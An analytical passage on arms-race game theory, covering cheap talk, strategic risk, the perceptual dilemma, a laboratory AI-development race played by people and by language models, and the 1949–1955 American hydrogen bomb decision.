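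- "Normal" types, with costs above 2.17, say they are doves. They stay unarmed if the rival says the same, and arm if it says it is a hawk.

The very tough types falsely claim to be doves, and nobody can tell them from the normal types. After an exchange of dovish messages, there is a 21% chance that the rival is about to arm, which is enough to justify arming for any state whose cost of arming is below 2.15. But no self-described dove has a cost between 1.79 and 2.17, so this fear leads no additional states to arm. The fairly tough types, whose costs fall in that range, would have armed out of fear and made others more afraid, but they have already identified themselves as hawks.

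No type gains by changing its message. Very tough types want to arm against an unarmed rival, and a dovish message gives them the best chance of that. Normal types that called themselves hawks would nearly always start an arms race, because most rivals are doves. Fairly tough types care most about matching the rival's choice, and a hawkish message determines that choice. A state with a cost of 2 expects to lose 1.915 by saying it is a hawk, 1.924 by posing as a dove and arming, and 2.069 by behaving like a normal type.

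Baliga and Sjöström prove that if the two sides can talk first, the probability of an arms race approaches zero as the gain from being the only side to arm approaches zero. The table applies their equations to the example. In every row, both sides would arm for certain if they could not talk.

| Gain from arming alone | Types that arm regardless | Neither arms | One arms alone | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
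| 0.5 | 5.6% | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 58% | 30% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| 0.001 | 0.01% | 93% | 6% | 1% |

Talk helps a lot, but it reliably brings peace only when temptation is very low. Even when only one type in ninety has a motive of its own to arm, there is still a 42% chance that at least one side arms. This kind of talk can help only if the gain is below about 0.86. At the original gain of 1, it can't help at all, because the equations have no solution.

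In many cases, talk replaces a mutual arms race with an outcome in which one side lies and arms while its trusting rival does not. Baliga and Sjöström show that this is unavoidable, because the most aggressive types of player will never identify themselves. Even so, every type expects to do better than if an arms race were certain.

The equilibrium is also fragile. The state with a cost of 2 prefers honesty to posing as a dove by about half of one percent. Both sides must also share an odd convention, in which two hawkish messages lead to restraint and a mixed pair leads to an arms race. If each expects the other to ignore the messages, both ignore them and arm, which is also an equilibrium. In another informative equilibrium, only about half of all pairs avoid arming when the temptation is very small. Talk makes a safer equilibrium possible, but the states still have to coordinate on it.

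Baliga and Sjöström match their three types to historical negotiators. In 1912, Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither Britain nor Germany would build battleships. They treat Britain as a sincere dove that was ready to arm if Germany refused, and Germany did refuse. Their insincere dove is Hitler, who signed a treaty in 1935 limiting the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's but did not intend to keep it. Their hawk is Ronald Reagan, who denounced the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it.

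These examples show that governments have used all three approaches, but they are weak evidence for the equilibrium because the labels depend on what each leader did later. Reagan's success also fits the model only if the Soviet Union counts as a hawk, since both sides arm when a hawk faces a dove.

### Weapons that deter and weapons that frighten

The weapons that states already have also affect how much they fear each other. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010) distinguish two motives for attack. The motive is predatory if a state attacks because it would gain from attacking a peaceful rival, and preemptive if it attacks because it fears being attacked first.

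In their model, more weapons always help keep the peace if both sides have complete information about their situation. Under what they call strategic risk, the two sides have different information, so neither can be sure what the other will do, and more weapons can make peace either easier or harder to sustain.

To see how this could happen, suppose that peace is worth 10 to each side and that the other payoffs change as both sides build up equal arsenals.

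| Weapons on each side | Attack a peaceful rival | Both attack | Suffer an attack while peaceful | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 11 | 4 | 3 | No peaceful equilibrium |
| More | 7 | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| Many, but exposed to a first strike | 6 | 0 | −8 | 67% |
| Many, and able to survive one | 0 | −20 | −22 | 17% |

With few weapons, each side would gain by attacking a peaceful rival, so peace is not an equilibrium. Such an attack becomes less attractive with each row down the table. Peace is an equilibrium in all three lower rows, so two sides that trusted each other completely could keep the peace in any of them.

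But a side that has doubts must also consider how much it would lose by waiting if its rival attacked. In the third row, that loss is 8, because a first strike would destroy weapons the victim depends on. The required confidence rises from 25% to 67%, even though the additional weapons have made an unprovoked attack less profitable. It falls again in the last row, where war is ruinous whoever starts it and striking first achieves little. Strategic risk therefore depends on the loss from waiting, as risk dominance does.

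Chassang and Padró i Miquel also find that unequal strength can make peace easier under strategic risk. One plausible reason is that a much stronger state has little to fear from a surprise attack, so its weaker rival has less reason to expect it to strike preemptively. They add that the prospect of peacekeepers may improve incentives for peace. If peacekeepers would limit the harm to a state that was attacked, that state could hold back even if it were less sure that its rival would too.

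Fear of a rival can make a state either more aggressive or more willing to back down. In the bargaining game in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019), fear leads to aggression only if conflict does fairly little damage and moving first is a large advantage. Otherwise, a state that expects aggression has more reason to back down, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each would rather swerve than crash. Deterring a rival would then be more useful than reassuring it.

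In their 2004 paper, Baliga and Sjöström point out that if striking first is too advantageous, the game is probably a prisoner's dilemma, in which talking doesn't help. Doubt about the rival is therefore most harmful when the advantage of striking first is large enough to make each side fear the other, but too small to make either an aggressor.

### What the superpowers said they wanted

The usual model of the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, the psychologist Plous (1985) proposed that the two sides were instead in a "perceptual dilemma". He drew on a survey of the US Senate, a survey of people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and public declarations from both countries.

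In a perceptual dilemma, each side most wants both to reduce their arms, and least wants to disarm while the other arms. But each believes that the other would most like to be the only one armed. Both sides have the preferences of an assurance game, and each thinks its rival has those of a prisoner's dilemma.

In a perceptual dilemma, each side is wrong about the other's preferences, and accurate information about them would make restraint worthwhile. In the chain reaction in Baliga and Sjöström's model, by contrast, no state has false beliefs. States arm even though they correctly judge that aggressors are rare.

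*The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993) added a survey of members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset, who estimated the preferences of American and Soviet leaders. Plous again concluded that a perceptual dilemma fitted the arms race better than a prisoner's dilemma. But he limited this claim to what were then recent years, and accepted that both sides' preferences had resembled those in a prisoner's dilemma during much of the Cold War.

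Politicians have good reason to say they want mutual disarmament even if they don't, because saying so makes them look peaceful and has no downside for them. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, the most aggressive types say the same things as the peaceful ones, so a survey of such states would find far more peaceful types than there were. What politicians say about their rivals is no more reliable, because a government that wanted more weapons for its own reasons would also describe the other side as a threat.

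The Soviet evidence is weaker still, because the respondents were stand-ins for the decision-makers. The Australian and Israeli politicians had less reason to flatter either superpower, but they could only infer what the superpowers' leaders wanted, partly from the same public declarations. Outsiders also disagreed with one another, since respondents in another Australian survey, which included federal parliamentarians and business, army and peace groups, saw a prisoner's dilemma more often than a perceptual dilemma.

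The surveys therefore make it plausible that each superpower misjudged the other, but they do not show that a safer equilibrium existed. Evidence of what leaders privately believed, or of how they responded when a rival held back to its own disadvantage, would be more convincing.

*Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, a second paper by Plous (1987), tested the response to such restraint in the laboratory. Participants played either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma. Their opponent either matched their choices from the start or cooperated unconditionally at first and then matched them. Matching from the start kept participants competitive in both games. When the opponent cooperated first, participants cooperated significantly more in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma.

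Plous therefore recommended a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives. Baliga and Sjöström's payoffs suggest why these might persuade a rival when words do not. A state that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses 10, whereas if it had armed, it would have lost only its cost of arming. The extra loss is 9.5 for an aggressive state whose cost of arming is 0.5, but only 2 for a peaceful state whose cost is 8. An aggressive state is therefore less likely to hold back just for show. A time limit caps the loss if the rival takes advantage, but if the initiative is so short that it carries almost no risk, an aggressive state can take it too.

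## An AI race played by people and by language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested pairs of people recruited online in a game that combined a prize for coming first with a danger that grows each time a player cuts corners. Neither Plous's games nor the weakest-link experiments had combined the two.

Each person played a company racing one other company for technological supremacy. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more units in that round, whatever the rival chose. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The company with the most steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2,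 and companies that tied split the prize.

At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. Losers kept their small earnings from the rounds and faced no risk. After each round, players saw each other's last choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

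### Two equilibria if players cannot react

Fernández Domingos and Han first analyse a simplified game, in which each player is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. Two safe players tie and expect 59 units each. A safe player with an unsafe rival loses and expects 5.4 units, while the rival gets 121.6 if it avoids a setback. Two unsafe players get 68 each if they avoid one.

Mutual unsafe play is the only equilibrium if the maximum risk is below 51.5%, and mutual safety is the only one if that risk is above 92.1%. Between those values both are equilibria, so two of the three treatments lie in a middle range like the one in the two-state model. The paper doesn't calculate the required confidence, but it can be calculated from these payoffs.

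| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Both unsafe | Safe alone | Equilibria | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Unsafe | No safe equilibrium |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Safe and unsafe | 68% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Safe and unsafe | 3% |

When the risk is 60%, a player that chooses safety against an unsafe rival loses 21.8 units compared with being unsafe too, while a player that is unsafe against a safe rival loses only 10.4 compared with choosing safety. At 90%, the first mistake loses 1.4 units, because an unsafe player will probably lose everything anyway, and the second loses 46.8. A player facing a 90% risk should therefore choose safety unless it is almost certain that its rival will be unsafe.

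At a maximum risk of 10%, both players do better if both are unsafe, so there is no dilemma. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the maximum risk passes 13.2%, and an assurance game at 51.5%.

### The model behind the experiment

The experiment's rules come from a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). The race has a fixed number of development steps. Unsafe players complete them faster, but each again risks a setback of its own. Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which assumes that members of a population tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own, rather than reason their way to an equilibrium.

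Han and colleagues find a "dilemma zone" when unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and the prize is close and very large. In this zone, where the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all played safe, but players copy one another and the population ends up playing unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should restrain unsafe behaviour inside the zone and leave it alone outside.

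The zone contains two different games, however. If only the prize matters and mutual safety is worth 1 to each player, then with a setback risk of *p*, a lone unsafe player expects 3(1 − *p*), two unsafe players expect 1.5(1 − *p*) each, and a lone safe player expects nothing. Mutual safety is an equilibrium only if *p* is at least 67%. From 33% to 67%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and safety needs enforcement. From 67% to 78%, it is an assurance game in which a player needs to be more than 50% confident that the other will play safe (82% at a risk of 70%, for instance), so reassurance could be enough. Above 78%, mutual unsafe play is still an equilibrium, but the required confidence is below 50%, and copying, which favours the risk-dominant equilibrium, leads the population to safety.

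Han and colleagues find that the zone grows as more players join, because a single unsafe player can win the race against a group of safe ones. They also find that when the prize is so distant that earnings along the way matter more, players are often safe without regulation. If the risk is low in such a race, society may gain if regulators encourage players to take more risk.

The amount of unsafe play also depends on how rivalries are distributed among players. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated the same race in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* and found much less unsafe play when a few players had many rivals and most had few. Networks in which everyone had the same number of rivals made almost no difference.

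### Equilibria if players can react

People in the experiment could change their choice from round to round, so Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that respond to the rival. A Conditionally Safe player is safe in the first round and then copies the rival's previous choice. A Conditionally Antisocial Safe player does the same but is unsafe in the first round. Of these two, the earlier model included only the Conditionally Safe strategy.

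The second is enough to rule out unconditional safety at every risk level. A player that starts with one unsafe round and then copies an always-safe rival stays half a step ahead for the rest of the race and wins the whole prize. Because it takes only one risk, its chance of a setback is only about 12% even when the maximum risk is 90%. Its expected payoff is then about 97 units, compared with 59 from mutual safety.

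At a maximum risk of 90%, the paper finds a single equilibrium, in which both players are Conditionally Safe and so never choose Unsafe. The riskier equilibrium disappears because the loser of the race now does better on average than the winner. A Conditionally Safe player who meets an always-unsafe rival falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there. Its expected payoff is 16.6 units, because it never faces a setback, compared with 11.8 for the winner.

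At 60%, the paper finds only unsafe equilibria, though the margin is narrow. Two Conditionally Safe players get 59 units each. If one of them starts with an unsafe round, the two take turns being unsafe, and the one that started this is half a step ahead whenever the race lasts an odd number of rounds. Under the paper's payoffs, that player's expected total is about 61.6 units, or 4% more.

Once players can react, neither treatment has both a safe and an unsafe equilibrium among these four strategies. Under the same payoffs, mutual conditional safety is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is above about 65%, and mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium when it is no higher than about 76%. An experiment on how people choose between a safer and a riskier equilibrium would do better to set the maximum risk between those two values, where both equilibria exist.

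### What the participants did

Both versions of the theory predict much less unsafe play at 90% than at 60%. In the simplified game, the required confidence falls from 68% to 3%. With four strategies, the only equilibria are unsafe at 60% and safe at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had also preregistered a prediction that unsafe play would fall.

From the second round onwards, participants chose Unsafe about equally often at both risk levels, 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The results also did not support the other registered hypothesis, that people who tolerated more risk in a separate gambling task would choose Unsafe more often.

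Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% treatment after seeing the first results. Participants in it chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more than in the other two treatments. But the treatments ran at different times and had different mixes of participants. South Africans made up 69% of the main sample in the 10% treatment, 23% in the 60% treatment and 43% in the 90% treatment. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, no treatment has a significant effect.

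Fernández Domingos and Han chose these exploratory regressions after the registered predictions had failed, to find what did predict unsafe play. The regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 choices.

The rival's last move was the strongest predictor of whether a participant chose Unsafe. The odds were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the registered regression, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, gives a much smaller estimate that narrowly misses significance (*p* = 0.057). Still, the pairs were matched at random, so two players had little reason to play alike unless they were reacting to each other.

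The odds of choosing Unsafe later were also about a third higher for participants who chose it in the first round. This effect is weaker and only marginally significant once the regression includes the previous round and the state of the race.

The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, each step a player is ahead reduces the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only if both players were safe in the previous round. That result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the first-round choice. After a participant's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect is slightly reversed, with leaders more likely to be unsafe again. These data don't establish that falling behind is the main cause of unsafe choices, though it may well make some people take risks.

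Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. The experiment can't test this directly, because every participant faced a rival and the same prize. A treatment in which people developed the technology alone, or competed for a smaller prize, would show how much of the unsafe play competition caused.

The experiment shows that a large change in incentives need not change behaviour. Nearly all pairs in the minimum-effort experiments found the best outcome, whereas the pairs here made unsafe choices more than half the time, even when mutual safety required almost no trust. One possible reason is that the benefit of an unsafe choice was immediate and certain, while its drawback was a small increase in a risk that would matter only at the end. If so, the participants went wrong partly because they miscalculated, and greater trust in their rivals would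 not have fixed that.

### How the authors explain the results

To explain the participants' choices, Fernández Domingos and Han simulate a population of 100 players who use the four strategies. Players copy others who earn more, and sometimes switch strategy at random. When earnings strongly influence copying, Always Unsafe is the most common strategy up to a maximum risk of about 20%. The conditional strategy with an unsafe start is the most common from there to about 60%, and Conditionally Safe is the most common above that. In that case, unsafe play is very common up to 60% and almost absent at 90%, which is quite unlike what people did.

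The model fits the data better when earnings have very little influence on whom players copy. With the best-fitting value, a player is 52.5% likely to copy someone who earns 10 units more, compared with 50% for someone who earns the same. Fernández Domingos and Han interpret this as the noise expected in human behaviour. But a model in which earnings barely matter will predict a mixture of safe and unsafe play under almost any rules, so the fit is only weak support for the four strategies. Players' response to their rival's last move is better evidence that people use conditional strategies, and it also appears in many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

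### A danger that only a winner faces

The experiment's main limit as evidence about AI disasters is that an unsafe company risks only its own earnings. Fernández Domingos and Han chose this design to isolate each player's own incentives, and they acknowledge that many real safety failures harm others.

Suppose instead that one company's setback also wiped out the other's earnings. Mutual safety in the simplified game would still be an equilibrium when the maximum risk is above 51.5%, but a safe company would no longer be protected from its rival's mistakes. If two unsafe companies always suffered the setback together because their methods shared a flaw, being unsafe would be the best response to an unsafe rival at any maximum risk below 100%. Polborn's race follows the same logic, since one player's restraint does not reduce the danger from another.

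Changing the setback from private to shared matters most when the maximum risk is 90%. With a private setback, a Conditionally Safe player can fall behind and let its unsafe rival take the risk, so mutual unsafe play is not an equilibrium. With a shared setback, falling behind offers no protection, and mutual unsafe play becomes an equilibrium again alongside mutual conditional safety. The chance of a disaster would be 90% under mutual unsafe play and zero under mutual conditional safety.

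Han and colleagues report that, when the prize is close, sharing the setback does not change their results. This makes sense in their model because a safe player who has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose. That would be a poor assumption about a disaster that killed people or destroyed property outside the race.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested how large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, played the same race. Both researchers from the experiment were part of the larger team behind this study. The team tested two OpenAI models, three Google models and two Anthropic models. Each model played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself, ten at each level of maximum risk. A prompt gave the model the state of the race before every choice, and separate software calculated the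 results.

The table gives the share of unsafe choices for the five models with published figures at each risk level. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
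| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Google models became safer as the risk rose, while the OpenAI models showed no consistent response. The two Anthropic models were safer on average than people. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe in 22% of the first five rounds and Claude Opus 5 in 33%. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at 90%, and its 33% average implies that it was nearly always safe at 60% too.

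In the simplified game, that is the equilibrium with the least risk at each level, but the conditions made it unusually easy to reach. Two copies of a model that receive equivalent prompts will often make the same choice, so a safe copy runs little risk of meeting an unsafe one. At a maximum risk of 60%, where a player needs 68% confidence in its rival, this similarity could substitute for trust. Races between different models would be a harder and more realistic test, since rival companies deploy different systems.

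People's play varied much more than any one model's. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each player's race into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into just three. A model can also match how often people choose Unsafe on average without behaving like a group of people. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's last move, the best predictor of people's choices, did little to predict its own. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people in this respect, although it chose Unsafe far less often.

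It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that isn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Its share of unsafe choices also ranged from zero to about a third, depending on which of eight stories was used to present the same rules. Larger models may understand the game much better, and five of the seven tested were small or low-cost versions, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable systems.

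Instructions had a larger effect than the rules of the race. When the prompt described the company's executive as highly tolerant of risk instead of highly cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The participants' own tolerance of risk was almost unrelated to their choices. If companies used such models to make development decisions, the safety of the race might depend more on how each company instructed its model than on the payoffs.

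Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model shows the steady increase one might expect from Han and colleagues' finding that more players widen the dilemma zone. The study had only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and no matching two-player races, so it can't show whether extra rivals make these models less safe.

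## The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1955

Experimenters set the payoffs in a laboratory race and tell the players what they are, but governments have to guess each other's payoffs, and historians have to reconstruct those guesses from documents. The American decision to develop the hydrogen bomb is unusually well documented. The records include a written proposal for an agreement that might have kept both superpowers from building it.

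An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, uses a fission bomb to ignite fusion, in which light atoms such as deuterium join together. The Soviet Union first tested a fission bomb in August 1949, and President Truman announced it on 23 September. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the American nuclear programme, and one of its members, Lewis Strauss, soon urged the others to respond with an intensive effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. At his request, the Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to do so.

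### Two kinds of restraint

The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. It expected the bomb to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones. Once the ignition problem was solved, adding more deuterium, which was cheap, would make the explosion as large as the means of delivery allowed.

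All eight members present opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about whether American restraint should depend on what the Soviet Union did. Six, including the chairman J. Robert Oppenheimer and Harvard's president James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the Super. They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union ever used the weapon, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its large stock of atomic bombs. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example.

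The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex. They wanted the President to declare that starting a hydrogen bomb programme was wrong, and to invite other nations to join "a solemn pledge not to proceed". They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because the United States could very probably detect another country's test from outside that country. The American stockpile already provided the means to retaliate if a country broke the pledge.

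The majority thought restraint was the better choice whatever the Soviet Union did, so their position did not require the United States to trust its rival. Strauss wanted to "stay ahead", which suggests that he preferred building the bomb whether or not the Soviet Union built one. If both governments had shared his preferences, the race would have been a prisoner's dilemma. Fermi and Rabi wanted each side to hold back as long as the other did, which is how players behave in an assurance game.

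Neither group proposed general disarmament. The same report recommended more work on tactical atomic weapons, urgent studies of how to produce more fissionable material, and a new neutron source. Among other things, this source could make tritium, a form of hydrogen that the Super would almost certainly need. These measures would have reduced the harm to the United States if a pledge had failed.

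Nobody can calculate how much disaster risk a successful pledge would have removed. Both countries would still have had growing stockpiles of fission bombs. A pledge would have limited the destruction in a nuclear war, but it might not have made war less likely, and it could have made war more likely if hydrogen bombs are a better deterrent than fission bombs. The report comes closest to describing a shared disaster when the majority expresses alarm that radioactivity from only a few very large bombs might have global effects.

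### How the question reached Truman

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the decision in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. The five commissioners split three to two against the Super. Truman then asked a committee of three for advice: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal.

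The Joint Chiefs of Staff had meanwhile sent Truman a paper arguing that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon when the United States did not, and that a unilateral American decision to hold back would not stop others from developing it. Truman met the committee of three for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to Acheson's assistant, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it and, when everyone nodded, said that the United States had no choice.

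Truman asked what the Soviet Union could do, but not what it would do if the United States offered to hold back. The Joint Chiefs considered only unilateral restraint. Acheson could not see why an American example would lead the Soviet Union to hold back too, and Bundy agrees that Oppenheimer and Conant never gave a solid reason to think it would.

Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options in front of him, but he objects that nobody offered a third, an agreement that neither country would test a thermonuclear bomb. Fermi and Rabi's annex contained the essence of this idea, but there is no record that anyone asked them to develop it, and they did not press it themselves.

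Foster recalled in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, a 1952 memorandum he wrote as acting Secretary of Defense, that Truman had told officials to develop the means of delivering a hydrogen bomb while they were finding out whether the bomb was possible.

Secrecy helps explain why the third option went unexamined. Few people knew there was a decision to make, and Truman wanted to make it before a public debate began. Earlier negotiations also counted against a simple ban. In 1946, the United States had proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. Oppenheimer warned George Kennan, the head of policy planning at the State Department, that any less binding plan would cause too much dissent to win approval in time.

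The governments in Baliga and Sjöström's model know what the safer outcome is. In 1949, however, the American government never worked out what a safer outcome would require, so it never considered whether the Soviet Union could be trusted to keep to it.

Truman also had more to lose from misplaced trust than his country did. Bundy argues that any president who held back unilaterally would have suffered severe political damage if the Soviet Union had then seemed to make a breakthrough, even if the United States had been in little military danger.

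### What holding back alone would have cost

Strauss claimed that if the United States had begun only after a successful Soviet test, there was no reason to think it would have had time to catch up. The physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, compared the two countries' tests in his book *The Advisors* and concluded that the United States would have had plenty of time. The dates of the main events help explain why they disagreed.

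| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January 1950 | Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb |
| 26 February 1950 | Soviet government orders work on two designs |
| 1 November 1952 | First American two-stage test, "Mike" (about 10 megatons) |
| 12 August 1953 | First Soviet thermonuclear test, single-stage (about 400 kilotons) |
| 1 March 1954 | American "Bravo" test (about 15 megatons) |
| 22 November 1955 | First Soviet two-stage test (about 1.6 megatons) |

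The gap between the two countries is nine months if the Soviet test of 1953 counts as equivalent to Mike, and three years if it does not. The 1953 bomb had a single stage, in which conventional explosives compressed layers of fuel. A two-stage bomb uses the energy of a separate fission explosion to compress its fusion fuel, which makes enormous yields practical. *Soviet Thermonuclear Development*, a research note by the historian David Holloway, supports York's finding that the 1953 device was not a superbomb.

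The first Soviet thermonuclear bomb also added little to what a large fission bomb could do. Goncharov's history of the Soviet programme, *The Race Accelerates* (1996), describes a Soviet fission bomb designed to yield several hundred kilotons, which was ready in the first half of 1953. The United States had successfully tested a comparable fission bomb in 1952, so even without hydrogen bombs it would not have been at the Soviet Union's mercy in August 1953.

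The margin would have been narrower in 1955. The United States took 33 months to get from Truman's order to the Mike test. If it had started in August 1953 and taken just as long, it would have tested a two-stage bomb in May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union. Theoretical work done in the meantime could have closed that gap.

The Soviet Union might also have been slower without American tests to learn from. According to Goncharov, reports of Bravo convinced Soviet scientists that an effective design existed and that it had to have two stages. They discovered the crucial mechanism, compression by radiation from the fission bomb, that March and April.

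In the meantime, the United States would have relied on its fission bombs. Holloway describes a May 1949 report for the Joint Chiefs that found an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The prospect of losing seventy cities might still have deterred Stalin from using a hydrogen bomb, but officers who had to plan how to win a war had a reason to want a bigger bomb, whether or not the Soviet Union built one.

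Some of those who weighed the decision lacked the figures to judge this. Kennan, for example, never knew how many fission bombs the United States had or how powerful they were.

To illustrate with invented payoffs, suppose the United States valued mutual restraint at 10, being the only country with the bomb at 8, and both countries having it at 4. If being the only one without it was worth −14, as Strauss's fears suggest, the United States needed to be at least 90% confident of Soviet restraint before holding back. If it could catch up so quickly that the same position was worth 3, it needed to be only 33% confident. Strauss and York therefore disagreed mostly about how much the United States had to trust the Soviet Union before choosing restraint. But if American leaders valued being the only country with the bomb at more than 10, mutual restraint was not an equilibrium however fast they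 could catch up, unless the Soviet Union could respond to a breach.

### Whether each side could see the other's tests

Restraint that depends on the rival's restraint works only if each side can tell when the other has stopped holding back. Testing made this possible for the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee thought that only a test could establish whether a design worked, and that many tests might be necessary. A country could do theoretical work in secret, but it could not be sure it had a weapon without setting off an explosion that others could detect. A test ban could therefore have been verified without inspectors, unlike the later ban on biological weapons.

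The United States had already detected the first Soviet fission test from outside Soviet territory, and it detected the August 1953 test the same way. United Press' *Soviets Report Blast While Counseling West Not to Become Alarmed* quotes Strauss, by then the Commission's chairman, as saying that some information arrived on the night of the test and that later information indicated the explosion had involved both fission and fusion. Strauss made this public eight days after the test, so Fermi and Rabi were right about what American detectors could do.

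Detection also has to come early enough to allow a response. In 1952, American officials expected to need about 18 months after a successful test to add thermonuclear weapons to the stockpile, because the Mike device was far too heavy to be a practical bomb. The Soviet device of 1953 was already a bomb that an aircraft could carry. If the Soviets had broken a ban, the United States might therefore have had less time to respond than its own experience suggested.

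The two governments would also have had to agree on what they were banning. The committee strongly supported work on "boosters", which use a little fusion to make a fission bomb more powerful, and expected tests of them in 1951. Fermi and Rabi's pledge covered weapons a hundred to a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The ban Bundy sketches would have covered any test with a thermonuclear reaction large enough to be detected in the atmosphere outside the testing country. The Soviet bomb of 1953 was about twenty times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, so it would have broken Bundy's ban but arguably not the pledge. If the limit had been ambiguous, one side could have tested a weapon it thought was allowed, and the other could have seen a breach and resumed its own programme.

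The Soviet Union would also have needed to detect American tests, and the evidence that it could is weaker. On 2 December 1952, a month after Mike, Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet programme, wrote that "certain data transmitted to us" pointed to American tests of this type. Goncharov quotes the memo, which does not specify whether the data came from detectors, spies or the press. If Soviet leaders could not have verified American compliance themselves, a pledge would have required them to trust the Americans more than the Americans had to trust them.

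### The proposal to stop before the first test

A ban on thermonuclear tests could prevent thermonuclear weapons only if it came before the first successful test. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, recognized this in early 1952. He, Oppenheimer and Allen Dulles of the CIA belonged to the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament, which advised the State Department.

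The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that on 6 May Bush suggested telling the Soviet Union that the United States would not test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviets gave the same assurance. The Americans would then learn, without inspecting Soviet territory, whether the Soviet Union kept its word. He offered this as an example of the kind of test they might devise, not as a firm proposal.

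John Ferguson, of the department's planning staff, objected that a ban without inspection would undermine the American position that disclosure and verification had to come first in any disarmament agreement. The meeting still agreed that the idea deserved careful consideration. The panel later argued for postponing the American test, and Bush took his case to Acheson, who would not try to change the plan. Nobody asked Truman to delay the test so that the two countries could seek a ban. The United States exploded Mike on 1 November, three days before a presidential election.

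Bush's offer would at first have revealed little about Soviet sincerity. By the end of 1951, the Soviet government had moved its planned test from 1952 to March 1953, and its scientists were not ready until that August. The Soviet government could have accepted the ban and kept preparing its bomb without giving up anything for more than a year, while the United States would have had to postpone a test it was almost ready to carry out. Soviet compliance would have been evidence of sincerity only once the Soviet bomb was ready, five months after Stalin's death.

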